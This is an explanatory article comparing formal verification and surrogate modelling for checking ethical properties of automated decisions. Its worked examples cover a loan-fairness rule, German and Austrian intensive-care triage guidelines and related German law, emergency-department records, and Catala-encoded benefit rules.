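# Formal verification of automated decision systems for ethical properties, compared with surrogate modelling

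## Automated decisions, proofs about them, and simpler models of them

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people, or actions that affect them, such as whether a bank lends, whether an office pays a benefit, or who gets a job interview or an intensive-care bed. Formal verification establishes, by mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis, whether such a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Surrogate modelling fits a simpler, readable model to the system's decisions, and people study that model instead of the original. Verification developed in hardware and software engineering. Surrogates of this kind date back to the 1990s, when researchers began to extract rules and decision trees from unreadable neural networks.

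Some decision systems consist of hand-written rules, such as a benefits regulation written as code. Others are trained on past cases. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision, and a tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often by a vote. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) treats trained classifiers as programs, because a decision tree or a neural network can be written using only assignments, arithmetic and if-then-else conditions. The mathematics that applies to programs therefore also applies, in principle, to trained classifiers.

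Transparency is the ability of affected people, operators or auditors to learn how an automated system reaches its decisions. Ethical assurance is enough evidence to be confident that the system meets stated ethical requirements. A system can have one without the other. For example, a lender may publish its whole scoring formula without anyone having checked whether some combination of inputs makes an applicant's sex decisive, and a proof that sex is never decisive would not explain why the lender refused a particular applicant.

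In practice, people use both surrogate models and proofs to find out how a system decides and whether it meets a requirement, although surrogates seem better suited to the first question and proofs to the second. Cociancig, Lüth and Drechsler, in a paper on hospital triage in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021*, edited by Schäfer and Quint (2021), list surrogate modelling and formal verification as approaches to transparent decisions. Their two examples of German software also show the difference between a system that is easy to understand and one that is open to inspection. SmED, which helps on-call medical services choose between a general practitioner and an emergency clinic, appeared to run on fixed rules, but outsiders could not inspect it. OPTINOFA, a tool for judging how urgently a patient needs treatment, used AI, and its developers planned to make it open.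 Even with full access to OPTINOFA, an outsider could still need a surrogate or a proof to understand its decisions.

### Stating a requirement and proving it

In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2021) makes the general case for applying formal verification to AI. She begins with failures such as risk-assessment tools in US courts biased against Black people, recruiting tools biased against women, and image classifiers that a little graffiti on a stop sign can fool. A proof covers a very large or infinite set of inputs at once, which testing them one at a time can never do. Wing writes the task as M ⊨ P, or "M satisfies P", where M is the system and P is the property. For example, M might be a program whose parts share data, and P the claim that those parts never get stuck waiting for one another. Formal methods had early successes in verifying cache coherence protocols,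 which keep a computer's several copies of the same data consistent, and in finding bugs in device drivers. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use such methods.

A specification states P precisely, along with the assumptions made in checking it. The input domain is the set of inputs that the proof covers, such as every applicant aged 18 to 100 with an income between zero and some ceiling. A proof shows that P holds for every input in that domain, whether or not anyone with those values ever applies. A counterexample is a specific input, pair of inputs or sequence of steps that violates the specification, and one is enough to show that P does not hold throughout the domain.

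Verification uses several kinds of tool. Model checking explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a logical property holds. Theorem proving derives the property step by step from axioms and definitions, and software checks each step. Constraint solving expresses a violation as a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and an SMT solver determines whether all of them can be true at once. If they cannot, no violation exists. Runtime monitoring checks the decisions a system makes as it runs, so it covers only the cases that occur.

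A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returned "don't know" would be sound. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods for neural networks that are both sound and complete. The most direct methods encode the whole network as one system of constraints and can handle at most a few thousand units. The leading tools instead combine quick estimates of a network's possible outputs with a search that splits the hard cases, but most networks in use are still far beyond what anyone can fully verify.

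Wing proposes changing the formula for learned systems. Engineers already write E, M ⊨ P when the result depends on an environment E, such as the traffic around a car. For a machine-learned model, she writes D, M ⊨ P, where D states the assumptions about the data, including unseen data. One reason is that learned models, and many of the properties people want from them, involve probabilities. Another is that developers build a model for only some kinds of data. Ideally, a recruiting tool would be fair on future pools of applicants that resemble the present one, though it need not be fair on every conceivable pool. Stating this property requires a definition of "resemble".

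Wing acknowledges that this looks circular, since the assumptions in D may well be the same ones that went into building M. She suggests checking D with separate statistical tools, or starting from a specification small enough to inspect by hand and refining it step by step, but the article does not test either proposal. She also accepts that verification of AI "will be limited to what can be formalized". This limit is significant because her list of properties that trustworthy AI should have includes whether the developers collected their data ethically, which no theorem about M could settle.

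Somebody also has to choose P. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) names regulators, designers and users as possible sources of ethical requirements. It distinguishes verification, which compares a system with its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether the system does what the people concerned want. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the ideal requirement, that a machine always chooses the most ethical action, is difficult and perhaps impossible to formalise. The paper offers two substitutes. The first is to prove that the reasoning mechanism works as designed, which often means that it always picks the least unethical option according to its ethical theory. The second is to test the rules themselves with scenarios. For example, a smart-home system should evacuate the house in a fire whether it is day or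 night.

Even a well-chosen property is about a description of the world, which can be wrong. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a small program that ranks possible actions by ethical properties such as respect for autonomy. The program takes as given whether an action violates autonomy. If an earlier component labels a manipulative message as harmless, the program makes a bad choice even though its reasoning is correct and any proof of its correctness still holds.

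### What a check has to inspect

Ethical requirements differ in how much of a system's behaviour one must examine to find a violation, and this largely determines which tools can check them.

Some requirements concern one decision at a time, so a single input can serve as a counterexample. One such requirement is "No applicant in the top income band with a permanent job gets a refusal." Each entry in Drechsler and Plump's ranking is another, where a test returns 1 if an action violates the property and 0 otherwise.

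Other requirements compare a pair of decisions. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in relevant respects receive the same or nearly the same decision. *Fairify* (2022) uses a strict version, in which two people who differ only in protected attributes must get the same prediction. Protected attributes are characteristics such as race, sex or age that should have no influence on decisions, or only a limited one. No single decision can violate this requirement on its own, since a refusal is a violation only if an otherwise identical applicant of the other sex would have got the loan. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, because it relates several runs of the same program. *CertiFair* (2022) handles it by joining two copies of a neural network into one larger "product" network that takes a pair of inputs and gives a pair of outputs, so that standard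 verification techniques apply. Some requirements unrelated to discrimination also compare two applicants, such as "a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal".

Other requirements apply to a sequence of steps. Drechsler and Plump give the examples of a human authorisation that must come before a protected action, personal data that the system must later delete, and an emergency that calls for help within a fixed number of steps. They also describe how to simplify the authorisation case by adding a variable to the model that becomes true only after a valid authorisation, then checking that no protected action occurs in any state where the variable is false. Because the variable records whether authorisation has occurred, the check does not need to examine earlier steps.

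Group fairness concerns rates over a population. It requires that a rate, such as approvals or errors, be close to equal across groups. Albarghouthi and colleagues write one version as

Pr[approve | minority] / Pr[approve | not minority] > 1 − ε,

where ε is the shortfall one will tolerate. These probabilities mean nothing until someone says who applies, so the specification must include a population model, a probability distribution describing who is expected to come before the system. A lender's formula can pass for one town and fail for the next. *Fairify* has another objection to rates: they are averages, and equal amounts of discrimination against two groups can cancel out. Albarghouthi and colleagues do offer a version of individual fairness in terms of probability, in which similar people may receive different decisions provided this happens rarely enough. That is a much weaker promise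 than the strict version, and the name is the same.

Rates also change over time. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, study this by modelling decisions as sequences of coin tosses. Their monitor reads the outcomes one by one and gives an interval for the fairness measure. They call it sound if the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, which is weaker than soundness for a prover, where no error is allowed. If this probability applies only to each moment separately, rather than to all moments together, the monitor will almost surely be wrong at some point in an endless run. A running average is enough to track the approval rate so far. Predicting the long-run rate is impossible without assumptions about how the system changes, because a system that has refused everyone up to now might approve everyone from tomorrow.

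### Surrogate models and fidelity

A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model that somebody has fitted to imitate the decisions of another model. Vidal and Ferry put the general recipe in one line. Given the original model h, look among readable models s for the one that minimises

L(s, h) + λR(s),

where L measures disagreement with the original, R measures complexity, and λ sets how much fit one will give up for readability. The original's own outputs serve as the training labels, so a surrogate learns to reproduce the original's mistakes along with everything else.

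A global surrogate imitates the original over the whole range of inputs. TREPAN, an early example from 1995, extracts a decision tree from a neural network. A local surrogate imitates the original only near one case, and is used to answer questions like "what mattered for this applicant?" LIME, from 2016, does this with a simple linear model.

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which a surrogate agrees with the original model. Accuracy compares a model with what really happened, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong half the time. Like group fairness, fidelity depends on who applies. Most surrogates only have to match the original on a finite sample. Vidal and Ferry cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that an approximate surrogate adds a layer of opacity and possible error of its own. Exact surrogates give the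 same output as the original on every input in the domain. One method compiles a tree ensemble into a single equivalent tree. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, but the resulting surrogate carries the same kind of guarantee as a proof.

### A loan rule with fifty inputs

A case small enough to work through by hand shows how the two approaches can reach different conclusions. A bank sorts applicants into income bands i and job bands j, each running from 0 to 4, and records a group g, which is 0 or 1. It approves a loan when i + j − g ≥ 4, so members of group 1 need i + j to be one point higher than members of group 0 do. There are 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 possible inputs.

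The specification is strict individual fairness, which requires that, for every i and j, the decision is the same for g = 0 and g = 1. Checking this exhaustively takes 25 comparisons.

| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | **group decides** |
| i = 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse | **group decides** | approve |
| i = 2 | refuse | refuse | **group decides** | approve | approve |
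| i = 3 | refuse | **group decides** | approve | approve | approve |
| i = 4 | **group decides** | approve | approve | approve | approve |

In five of the 25 cells, the bank approves a member of group 0 and refuses a member of group 1 with the same income and job, so each of these cells is a counterexample. An auditor who tested five cells at random would miss all five counterexamples about 29% of the time.

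A solver would look for whole numbers i and j that satisfy i + j ≥ 4 (group 0 approved) and i + j − 1 < 4 (group 1 refused), without filling in the table. Both conditions hold only when i + j = 4. With a thousand bands each for income and job, the table would have a million cells, but the algebra would hardly change.

Whether a property holds can depend on the input domain. Suppose the bank asks for a proof covering only applicants with i ≥ 3 and j ≥ 2. Their bands add up to at least 5, so the bank approves all of them, whichever group they belong to, and the property holds. The proof is correct, but it is no use to an applicant with i = 2 and j = 2, because it doesn't cover them.

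A sound but incomplete verifier is also easy to build. One such verifier computes only the lowest and highest score that each group can reach, and declares the rule fair if both ranges are at or above 4 or both are below it. On the restricted domain the ranges are 5 to 8 and 4 to 7, so it correctly reports that the property holds. On the full domain they are 0 to 8 and −1 to 7, so the result is inconclusive. The result is still inconclusive for the rule "approve when i + j ≥ 4", even though that rule ignores the group and therefore satisfies the property.

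Approval rates depend on the population. If the bands are uniform in both groups, the bank approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a ratio of two thirds, which fails the group-fairness test for ε = 0.2. If group 1 is better off, so that 60% of its members have i + j ≥ 5, the rates are equal, although the bank still treats people in the same five cells differently depending on their group.

The rule "approve when i + j ≥ 4" can serve as a surrogate for the bank's rule. It agrees with the original on 45 of the 50 inputs, a fidelity of 90%. If the bands are uniform, fidelity rises to 98% when group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants, and to 99.8% when it makes up a hundredth. Most people would call that an excellent surrogate, and it shows how the bank decides better than a list of five counterexamples does. But it shows no dependence on group. All five of its errors are approvals of group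 1 members whom the bank refuses. Its fidelity within group 1 is 80% however small the group is, but the smaller the group, the less these errors lower the overall figure. Verifying the surrogate for individual fairness would produce a valid proof about the surrogate, but not about the bank's rule.

Adding one question to the surrogate, about the applicant's group when i + j is exactly 4, would make it match the bank's decisions on all 50 inputs. But because group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants, the question would raise fidelity by only two percentage points, and a fitting procedure that penalises complexity may well leave it out. The result of a local surrogate depends on which applicant it is fitted around. If the group is varied along with the bands, a local model fitted around an applicant with i = 2 and j = 2 can detect the dependence on group. Around an applicant with i = 4 and j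 = 4, every near neighbour gets a loan in either group, so a local model has no such dependence to detect.

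## Comparing intensive-care triage rules in Germany and Austria

Triage means sorting patients by priority when there are too few staff, beds or machines to treat everyone at once. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, medical societies in Germany and Austria issued guidelines for doctors who might have to decide which patients would get an intensive-care bed with a ventilator. In *Modeling for Explainability*, Cociancig, Lüth and Drechsler (2021) turned both guidelines into formal models and compared them, and they recommend the same kind of modelling for hospital software that makes triage decisions.

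The authors call their method surrogate modelling, but they translated a text into decision trees by hand, so they had no original decisions to measure the trees' fidelity against.

### From guideline to score

Both trees require every intensive-care patient to need the care, consent to it, and have some prospect of benefiting from it. Doctors following the German guideline consider the prospect of success early, while those following the Austrian one consider whether treatment is hopeless or disproportionate only when deciding whether to stop it. Cociancig and colleagues treat these as one criterion that the two countries apply at different points.

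Both countries' rules also include a health assessment, with five criteria in Germany and nine in Austria, which the authors converted into points. The SOFA score in the table rates organ failure, and the Clinical Frailty Scale rates general health, with higher numbers for frailer patients.

| Item | German points | Austrian points |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 0–24 | 0–24 |
| Other illnesses | 0–5, one for each | 1 if there are any |
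| Severe acute illness, such as pulmonary embolism | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1, as "other primary disease" |
| Positive COVID-19 test | 0 or 1 | none |
| Clinical Frailty Scale | 1–9 | 1 if the rating is 5 or more, as a stand-in for dementia |
| Heart, kidney and lung disease, weakened immune system | none | 0 or 1 for each |
| Total, as published | 1–40 | 1–31 |
| Intensive care | over 20 | over 15 |

The scoring has small gaps. In the paper's German scoring, patients with a total under 20 go to a general ward and those with a total over 20 go to intensive care, so a total of exactly 20 has no outcome. The ninth Austrian criterion, "other relevant criteria", has no points in the paper's description, and the other eight already add up to 31.

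A more serious problem is that the score gives sicker patients more points, and the patient with more points gets the bed. *Translating theories of justice into a practice model for triage* (Knochel, Schmolke and colleagues, 2023) summarises the German guideline, which Knochel helped to write. Under the guideline, doctors should allocate beds by how likely each patient is to survive to leave hospital. Severe organ failure and frailty tend to lower that likelihood, so the score may favour the patients whom the guideline would put last. The guideline also calls for a team from several professions to assess each patient individually and reach a consensus, which is hard to capture in a sum of points.

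The model also leaves out the shortage of beds. It compares each patient with a fixed cut-off, regardless of who else is waiting. In a real shortage, the number of beds largely determines how many patients get one, and the triage rule determines which patients do.

### One hundred synthetic patients

The authors generated random health data for 100 patients, scored them under the German rules, and converted the data for use with the Austrian rules. The German model admitted 39% of the patients to intensive care, and the Austrian model admitted 56%. The authors conclude that small differences between the procedures substantially affect how many patients get treatment, and possibly how many lives doctors save.

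The scoring systems are small enough to check every possible patient instead of a sample. The German items allow 2 × 25 × 2 × 6 × 9 = 5,400 combinations. The four extra yes-or-no items in the Austrian score multiply this by 16, giving 86,400. If patients with a German total of 20 go to the general ward, the German rule admits half of the 86,400 combinations to intensive care, or 43,200. The Austrian rule admits 44,544, or 51.6%. The two rules give different results for 8,064 combinations, of which 4,704 are admitted only by the Austrian rule and 3,360 only by the German rule.

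If every combination were equally likely, the gap in admissions would be 1.6 percentage points, but the study found a gap of 17. A random sample of 100 combinations would almost never show a gap that large, so the study's random data probably followed some other distribution, which the paper does not give. With all combinations equally likely, moving either country's cut-off by one point changes that country's admission rate by four percentage points, more than the 1.6-point gap between the countries.

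Individual disagreements are more informative than the percentages. A patient with a SOFA score of 12, a frailty rating of 5, and two other illnesses, heart failure and kidney failure, gets 19 German points, which means the general ward, and 16 Austrian points, which means intensive care. A patient with a SOFA score of 10, a frailty rating of 8, a positive COVID-19 test and two neurological illnesses gets 21 German points and an intensive-care bed, but only 12 Austrian points. The Austrian score can count heart and kidney failure twice, once among "other illnesses" and again under their own headings, while the German score gives up to nine points for frailty.

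### Entropy and information gain

The study also describes individual steps in the trees with two measures from information theory. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ P(xᵢ) log₂ P(xᵢ).

A yes-or-no question that splits patients evenly has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question that everyone answers the same way has an entropy of 0. For the prospect of success, the authors assume that 96% of patients pass, which was the average reported survival rate for COVID-19 in the two countries. This gives

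H = −(0.96 × log₂ 0.96 + 0.04 × log₂ 0.04) ≈ 0.24 bits,

in agreement with the published figure. However, the survival rate covers everyone with a reported infection, including people who were never ill enough to need a ventilator. If only half of the candidates for intensive care had a real prospect of success, the entropy would be 1.

Information gain measures how much the answer to a question a reduces uncertainty about an outcome T:

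IG(T, a) = H(T) − H(T | a),

where H(T | a) is the uncertainty that remains once the answer is known. For the prospect of success, the paper reports a gain of 0.76 bits in the German tree and 0.75 in the Austrian one. Neither figure can be right under this definition, because the answer to a question never carries more information than the question's own entropy, which is 0.24 here. The authors seem to have subtracted 0.24 from the entropy of the preceding step. In the German tree that step has an entropy of 1, by convention. In the Austrian tree, a value of 0.99 would fit, and 0.99 is the entropy of a split between 56% and 44%. The difference of 0.01, which the authors attribute to the position of the question in the procedure, would then come from their random patients.

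The order in which doctors ask questions affects each question's information gain, even when the same patients get beds. Suppose that doctors ask about the prospect of success first, that 96% of patients pass, and that 39% of those go on to get a bed. The answer then reduces uncertainty about the final decision by only about 0.03 bits. If doctors instead ask this question last, of patients who have met every other condition, the answer removes all the remaining uncertainty, a gain of 0.24 bits.

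Neither measure has much to do with ethics. The question "is the patient over 75?" might split a ward evenly and so have high entropy. A question about consent has almost no entropy if nearly everyone agrees to treatment, but a procedure that left out that question would be much worse.

### Bisimulation and the order of steps

For their other comparison, the authors modelled each guideline as a labelled transition system (Pr, Act, →), where Pr is a set of states, Act is a set of actions, and → is the set of possible transitions. P –μ→ P′ means that action μ can take the system from state P to state P′. In a triage procedure, a state is a stage in handling a patient, and an action might be "no consent" or "prospect of success".

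Bisimulation is a strict way of saying that two such systems behave alike. In its standard form, which the paper prints with a few slips, a relation R between states is a bisimulation if, whenever P R Q, the following hold for every action μ:

1. for every P′ with P –μ→ P′, there is a Q′ with Q –μ→ Q′ and P′ R Q′;
2. for every Q′ with Q –μ→ Q′, there is a P′ with P –μ→ P′ and P′ R Q′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, and two systems are bisimilar if their starting states are. In *Explainability is a Game for Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances*, Vlasman, Nanah Ji and colleagues describe the same idea as a game. One player, Spoiler, picks one of the two current states and takes a step from it. The other player, Duplicator, must answer with a matching step from the other state, and play continues from the two new states. The original pair is bisimilar exactly when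 Duplicator can keep matching Spoiler's steps forever, however Spoiler plays.

Cociancig and colleagues write R for the German states and Q for the Austrian ones, and pair those that have the same transitions:

R = {(R1, Q1), (R3, Q2), (R4, Q3), (R6, Q5)}.

Some states in the German system, such as R2 and R5, have no counterpart in the Austrian one. The authors therefore cannot prove the systems bisimilar, which they take as an indication that the systems behave differently.

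The conclusion is probably true, but the argument for it is incomplete. If the German procedure can reach R2 or R5 from R1, some paired state has a step to an unpaired one, so this relation is not a bisimulation, but another relation might be. Bisimilar systems can have different numbers of states, because several states in one may be paired with the same state in the other. For example, a procedure with two "refused" states, after which nothing more happens, can be bisimilar to a procedure with one.

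To show that no bisimulation exists, one can give a winning strategy for Spoiler, or a formula in Hennessy–Milner logic, a language for describing which steps are possible, that is true of one starting state and false of the other. For finite systems, a standard algorithm also settles the question. It starts with all states in one group and splits groups whose members can take different steps until no group needs splitting. The systems are bisimilar if their starting states are still together. A short proof that the German and Austrian procedures are not bisimilar is probably available, since the German one can assess the prospect of success at a stage where the Austrian one can't.

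It is less clear what a patient could learn from such a proof. Suppose that hospital A asks for consent and then assesses the prospect of success, while hospital B does the same in reverse. Both admit a patient only if both answers are yes, so they make the same decision for each of the four possible combinations of answers. But Spoiler wins in one move by taking the step "consents" from A's starting state, because B's starting state has no such step. According to the paper, systems that are not bisimilar may still have equal inputs and outputs.

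Bisimilar models can also represent different decisions. In both countries' trees, the health score leads to a step labelled "over 50%" or "under 50%". Transitions with the same label match, even though a 50% threshold selects different patients on the German score than on the Austrian one. Bisimilarity does not show that a rule is ethical either, since two hospitals that refuse everyone over 80 by the same steps are bisimilar.

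Still, the order of steps can matter ethically. Under the German model, a patient with no prospect of success never enters intensive care. Under the Austrian one, doctors may begin treatment and later withdraw it, which can be very different for the patient, the family and the staff. Comparing only who ends up with a bed could miss this difference, but the transition systems make it visible. However, any difference in order, important or trivial, makes two systems not bisimilar. In systems with probabilities, even a tiny change in a probability can break strict equivalence, so Vlasman and colleagues study distances between 0 and 1 as a less sensitive measure. Such a distance would show how far apart two procedures are, though it too would depend on the labels the modeller chose.

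### Checking that age alone never decides

Cociancig and colleagues concede that they cannot judge the fairness of either procedure, and write that "synthetic data is simply not suitable" for this. Yet their abstract concludes that the approach "ensures ethical decision-making in healthcare". Fairness is also difficult to judge because the German guideline's prohibition on discrimination by age, social characteristics or disability has no node in the tree. The prohibition applies to the procedure as a whole, so doctors don't carry it out as a separate step.

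A property check can express such a requirement directly. "No patient is refused because of age alone" might become "any two patients who differ only in age receive the same decision." The German model satisfies this property trivially, because age is not one of its inputs. The proof is valid but of very little use, since age could still influence decisions through frailty or a doctor's estimate of survival.

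Frailty is a better test. The model satisfies the property "greater frailty never turns an admission into a refusal", because each step up the frailty scale adds a point. This might falsely reassure a frail patient, because under the actual guideline frailty can count against them if it lowers their chance of survival. The stronger property "frailty makes no difference" fails. Two patients with 16 points from everything else and frailty ratings of 3 and 6 score 19 and 22, so only the frailer one is admitted.

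Formally checking the guideline itself would require details that its text doesn't provide. According to Knochel and colleagues, doctors must neither favour nor disadvantage anyone because of age or disability, but a disability or chronic condition may count when it is significantly relevant to the prognosis. If doctors use age to estimate survival, the rule passes when the specification changes only the age and holds the estimate fixed, but it can fail when the estimate may change with the age. Someone must make an ethical and legal decision about which of these "because of age alone" means.

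The specification would also have to include the competition for beds. A realistic rule takes a group of patients and a number of free beds, and returns the patients who get a bed. For two patients and one bed, the requirement might be that changing only their ages never changes who gets the bed. A solver could check this for a written rule, but it could not check whether a team of doctors estimates survival without prejudice.

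### German law since the guideline

When the guideline appeared in 2020, Germany had no law on pandemic triage. On 16 December 2021, after a complaint by people with severe disabilities, the Federal Constitutional Court ordered the legislature to act. In *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, the legal scholar Dederer (2021) pointed out that the Court had expressly decided only that the legislature must prevent people from being disadvantaged in triage because of disability. He argued that such a rule would make sense only as part of a general law on triage.

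Parliament responded in December 2022 with § 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. As the Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and not disability, age or degree of frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to agree after examining the patients independently. The section also prohibited "ex-post triage", taking a bed from one patient to give it to another. The 2020 guideline had allowed this, since doctors were to compare all patients whether or not treatment had begun.

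These rules are much easier to turn into specifications. The barred factors give properties about pairs of patients, and the study's German score would fail the frailty property. The ban on ex-post triage is a property of sequences, suitable for model checking. It requires that no transition takes a bed from a patient whose treatment still makes medical sense and gives it to someone else. The Austrian transition system could not express this property, because it follows one patient at a time and cannot represent the reason for a withdrawal.

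On 23 September 2025 the Constitutional Court declared § 5c void and incompatible with the constitutional guarantee of occupational freedom (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). The Court ruled that the federal government had no power to regulate triage in this way, and did not decide whether the rules themselves were acceptable. Two of the eight judges dissented. According to the Library of Congress, the ruling is retroactive, so legally § 5c was never in force. A proof that triage software complied with § 5c would still be correct, but it would no longer show compliance with any law.

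The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still applies. In reply to questions from the Green politician Wahlen (2025) in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, the Berlin government said that the states now have the power to legislate and that all 16 should have the same rules. *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, 2026) lists a uniform approach to triage on the agenda of the state health ministers' meeting in June 2026.

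There is still no agreement on what those rules should be. In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, set out its demands in *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. It wants to keep the ban on ex-post triage and rule out frailty scales in every case. Other illnesses could count only if they directly affect the chance of surviving intensive care. It also wants to stop doctors from comparing the survival chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving. The probability of survival would then be a threshold instead of a ranking, and doctors would need another way to choose between two patients who both pass, possibly a lottery. A program that ranked patients by their chances of survival would meet the 2020 guideline's main criterion but violate the proposed ban on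 comparisons.

### Records from an emergency department

Real records can show what guidelines and synthetic data cannot. In *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026) studied 413,893 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital using process mining, which reconstructs procedures from time-stamped events in computer records. The study covered ordinary emergency triage, not ventilator rationing. This triage ranks patients by urgency from level 1, for those who need life-saving help immediately, to level 5.

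The authors compared patients of different ages, races, genders, insurance types and languages within each urgency level. With so many visits, almost any difference is statistically significant, so they relied on the size of the differences. For decisions about where patients went after the emergency department, they used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). At levels 1 to 3, it was 0.04 to 0.07 for race and gender, 0.21 to 0.29 for age, 0.33 to 0.37 for insurance, and 0.42 to 0.49 for language. Differences in visit length were negligible, except for small ones by age at levels 4 and 5.

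They also measured how far each visit departed from the expected sequence of steps, and found the largest difference between insurance groups at level 3. But an algorithm had derived the expected sequence from the same records, so the measure shows departures from the hospital's usual practice, which may differ from what the triage rules require.

These figures show how staff treated real patients, including any times they ignored the rules, which a proof about a guideline could not establish. They do not show why the differences arose. An older patient may have stayed in hospital for good medical reasons, but the records contained no information on earlier or accompanying illnesses, so Andreswari and colleagues call for caution. Insurance is also partly a marker of age in the United States, where most people over 65 have Medicare.

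Missing data could explain some of the strongest associations. The study combined the emergency records with a table of hospital admissions and kept "unknown" as a category for insurance and language. If patients who went straight home were less likely to have these details recorded, "unknown" would be associated with being sent home, and insurance and language would appear to affect the decision even if staff had ignored them.

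## Checking benefit and tax rules written as programs

Benefit and tax rules are easier to formalise than triage guidelines because large parts of the law already describe a calculation. Governments run these calculations for millions of people, and mistakes can be expensive. More than half of Canada's civil servants had pay problems under the Phoenix payroll system, which was supposed to save C$70 million a year but led to C$2.2 billion of unplanned spending. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) traces such failures partly to the structure of the law, in which a general rule may have exceptions in many articles. Programmers have to gather these into one piece of code, which lawyers struggle to compare with the text of the law.

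Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present Catala, a programming language they designed with lawyers to keep the law and the code together. A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with the code for each article directly after it. A programmer and a lawyer write the code together, so that the lawyer makes the legal choices. The compiler then translates the file into an ordinary programming language.

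### General rules, exceptions and conflicts

Consider an invented housing benefit with three articles:

1. A tenant with a monthly income of up to €1,500 receives €200 a month.
2. A tenant who rents a single room receives €120.
3. A tenant with three or more children receives €260.

Catala represents this as a general rule with two exceptions:

⟨ single room :- €120, children ≥ 3 :- €260 | income ≤ €1,500 :- €200 ⟩

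The program looks at the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it gives the result. If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error, even if they would give the same amount. If none applies, the program uses the general rule, provided that its own condition holds. Otherwise there is no result, which means that the law as written does not cover the case. The invented benefit has five kinds of case:

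| Single room | Three or more children | Income up to €1,500 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes or no | **conflict** |
| yes | no | yes or no | €120 |
| no | yes | yes or no | €260 |
| no | no | yes | €200 |
| no | no | no | **no result** |

The conflict concerns a family with three children living in one room. Making Article 3 an exception to Article 2 would give the family €260, and the reverse would give them €120. A programmer could easily resolve the conflict either way, but this is a legal decision that a lawyer should make. The gap is probably harmless, since the drafters presumably meant tenants with higher incomes to get nothing, but no article contains this rule.

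To find the conflict, an SMT solver only has to check whether "single room" and "children ≥ 3" can both be true. In a real statute, the conditions depend on other calculations, which have their own exceptions. CUTECat, the tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala, therefore alternates between running the program and solving constraints, a technique called concolic testing. It might start with a childless tenant in a single room, who gets €120, and record that "single room" was true and "children ≥ 3" was false. It then reverses the last condition and uses the solver to find a tenant who fits, in this case one with three children. Running the program on this tenant produces the conflict. CUTECat continues until it has tried every combination of conditions it can reach, which takes five tenants in this example.

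These checks can miss a serious mistake. A tenant with an income of €5,000 and a single room gets €120, because an exception in Catala replaces the whole general rule, including its income limit. If the drafters wanted the limit to apply to everyone, the program is wrong even though it has no conflict or gap. To catch the mistake, someone would have to state and check a further property, such as "nobody with an income above €1,500 receives the benefit".

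Delaët, Merigoux and Fromherz (2021), in *Turning Catala into a Proof Platform for the Law*, propose checking properties of this kind. Their example comes from a 2012 decision of the French Constitutional Council against marginal tax rates above 70%. If a household's income rises by ΔI, its tax changes by ΔT and its benefits change by ΔB, the requirement is

(ΔT − ΔB) / ΔI ≤ 70%.

The invented benefit fails because a tenant with no children and a whole flat who gets a raise from €1,500 to €1,510 loses €200, a marginal rate of 2,000%. Delaët and colleagues planned to prove first that a program has no conflicts or gaps, then use that result to simplify the program, and finally prove the richer property about the simplified version. Their paper has no results for a real statute.

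### Errors in French family and housing benefits

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko tried Catala on French family benefits, which depend on the number of children, household income and place of residence. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and from executive orders, and the Catala version has about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. Its results matched those of the official online simulator on the team's test cases. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code, which is part of the open project OpenFisca. They found that the code applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, although the law exempts them. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error.

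The 2021 study examined only the simulator and its code, so its results don't establish whether any family received the wrong amount. Some later accounts overstate the finding. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, places the error in the production software of the agency that pays the benefits. The team found the error without a solver, because writing the program required them to read every article closely. A check for conflicts and gaps would have missed it, because OpenFisca had left out an exception and the general rule still gives exactly one answer without it.

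Housing benefits are a much larger system, with more than 5.5 million recipients and about €18 billion in payments a year. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, wanted to compare the agency's software with the law. Part of the software was public but unreadable in practice, and the agency had not published the rest. They therefore rebuilt the calculation from 106 pages of legal text, which took one and a half to two months. They found mistakes in the law itself. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022.

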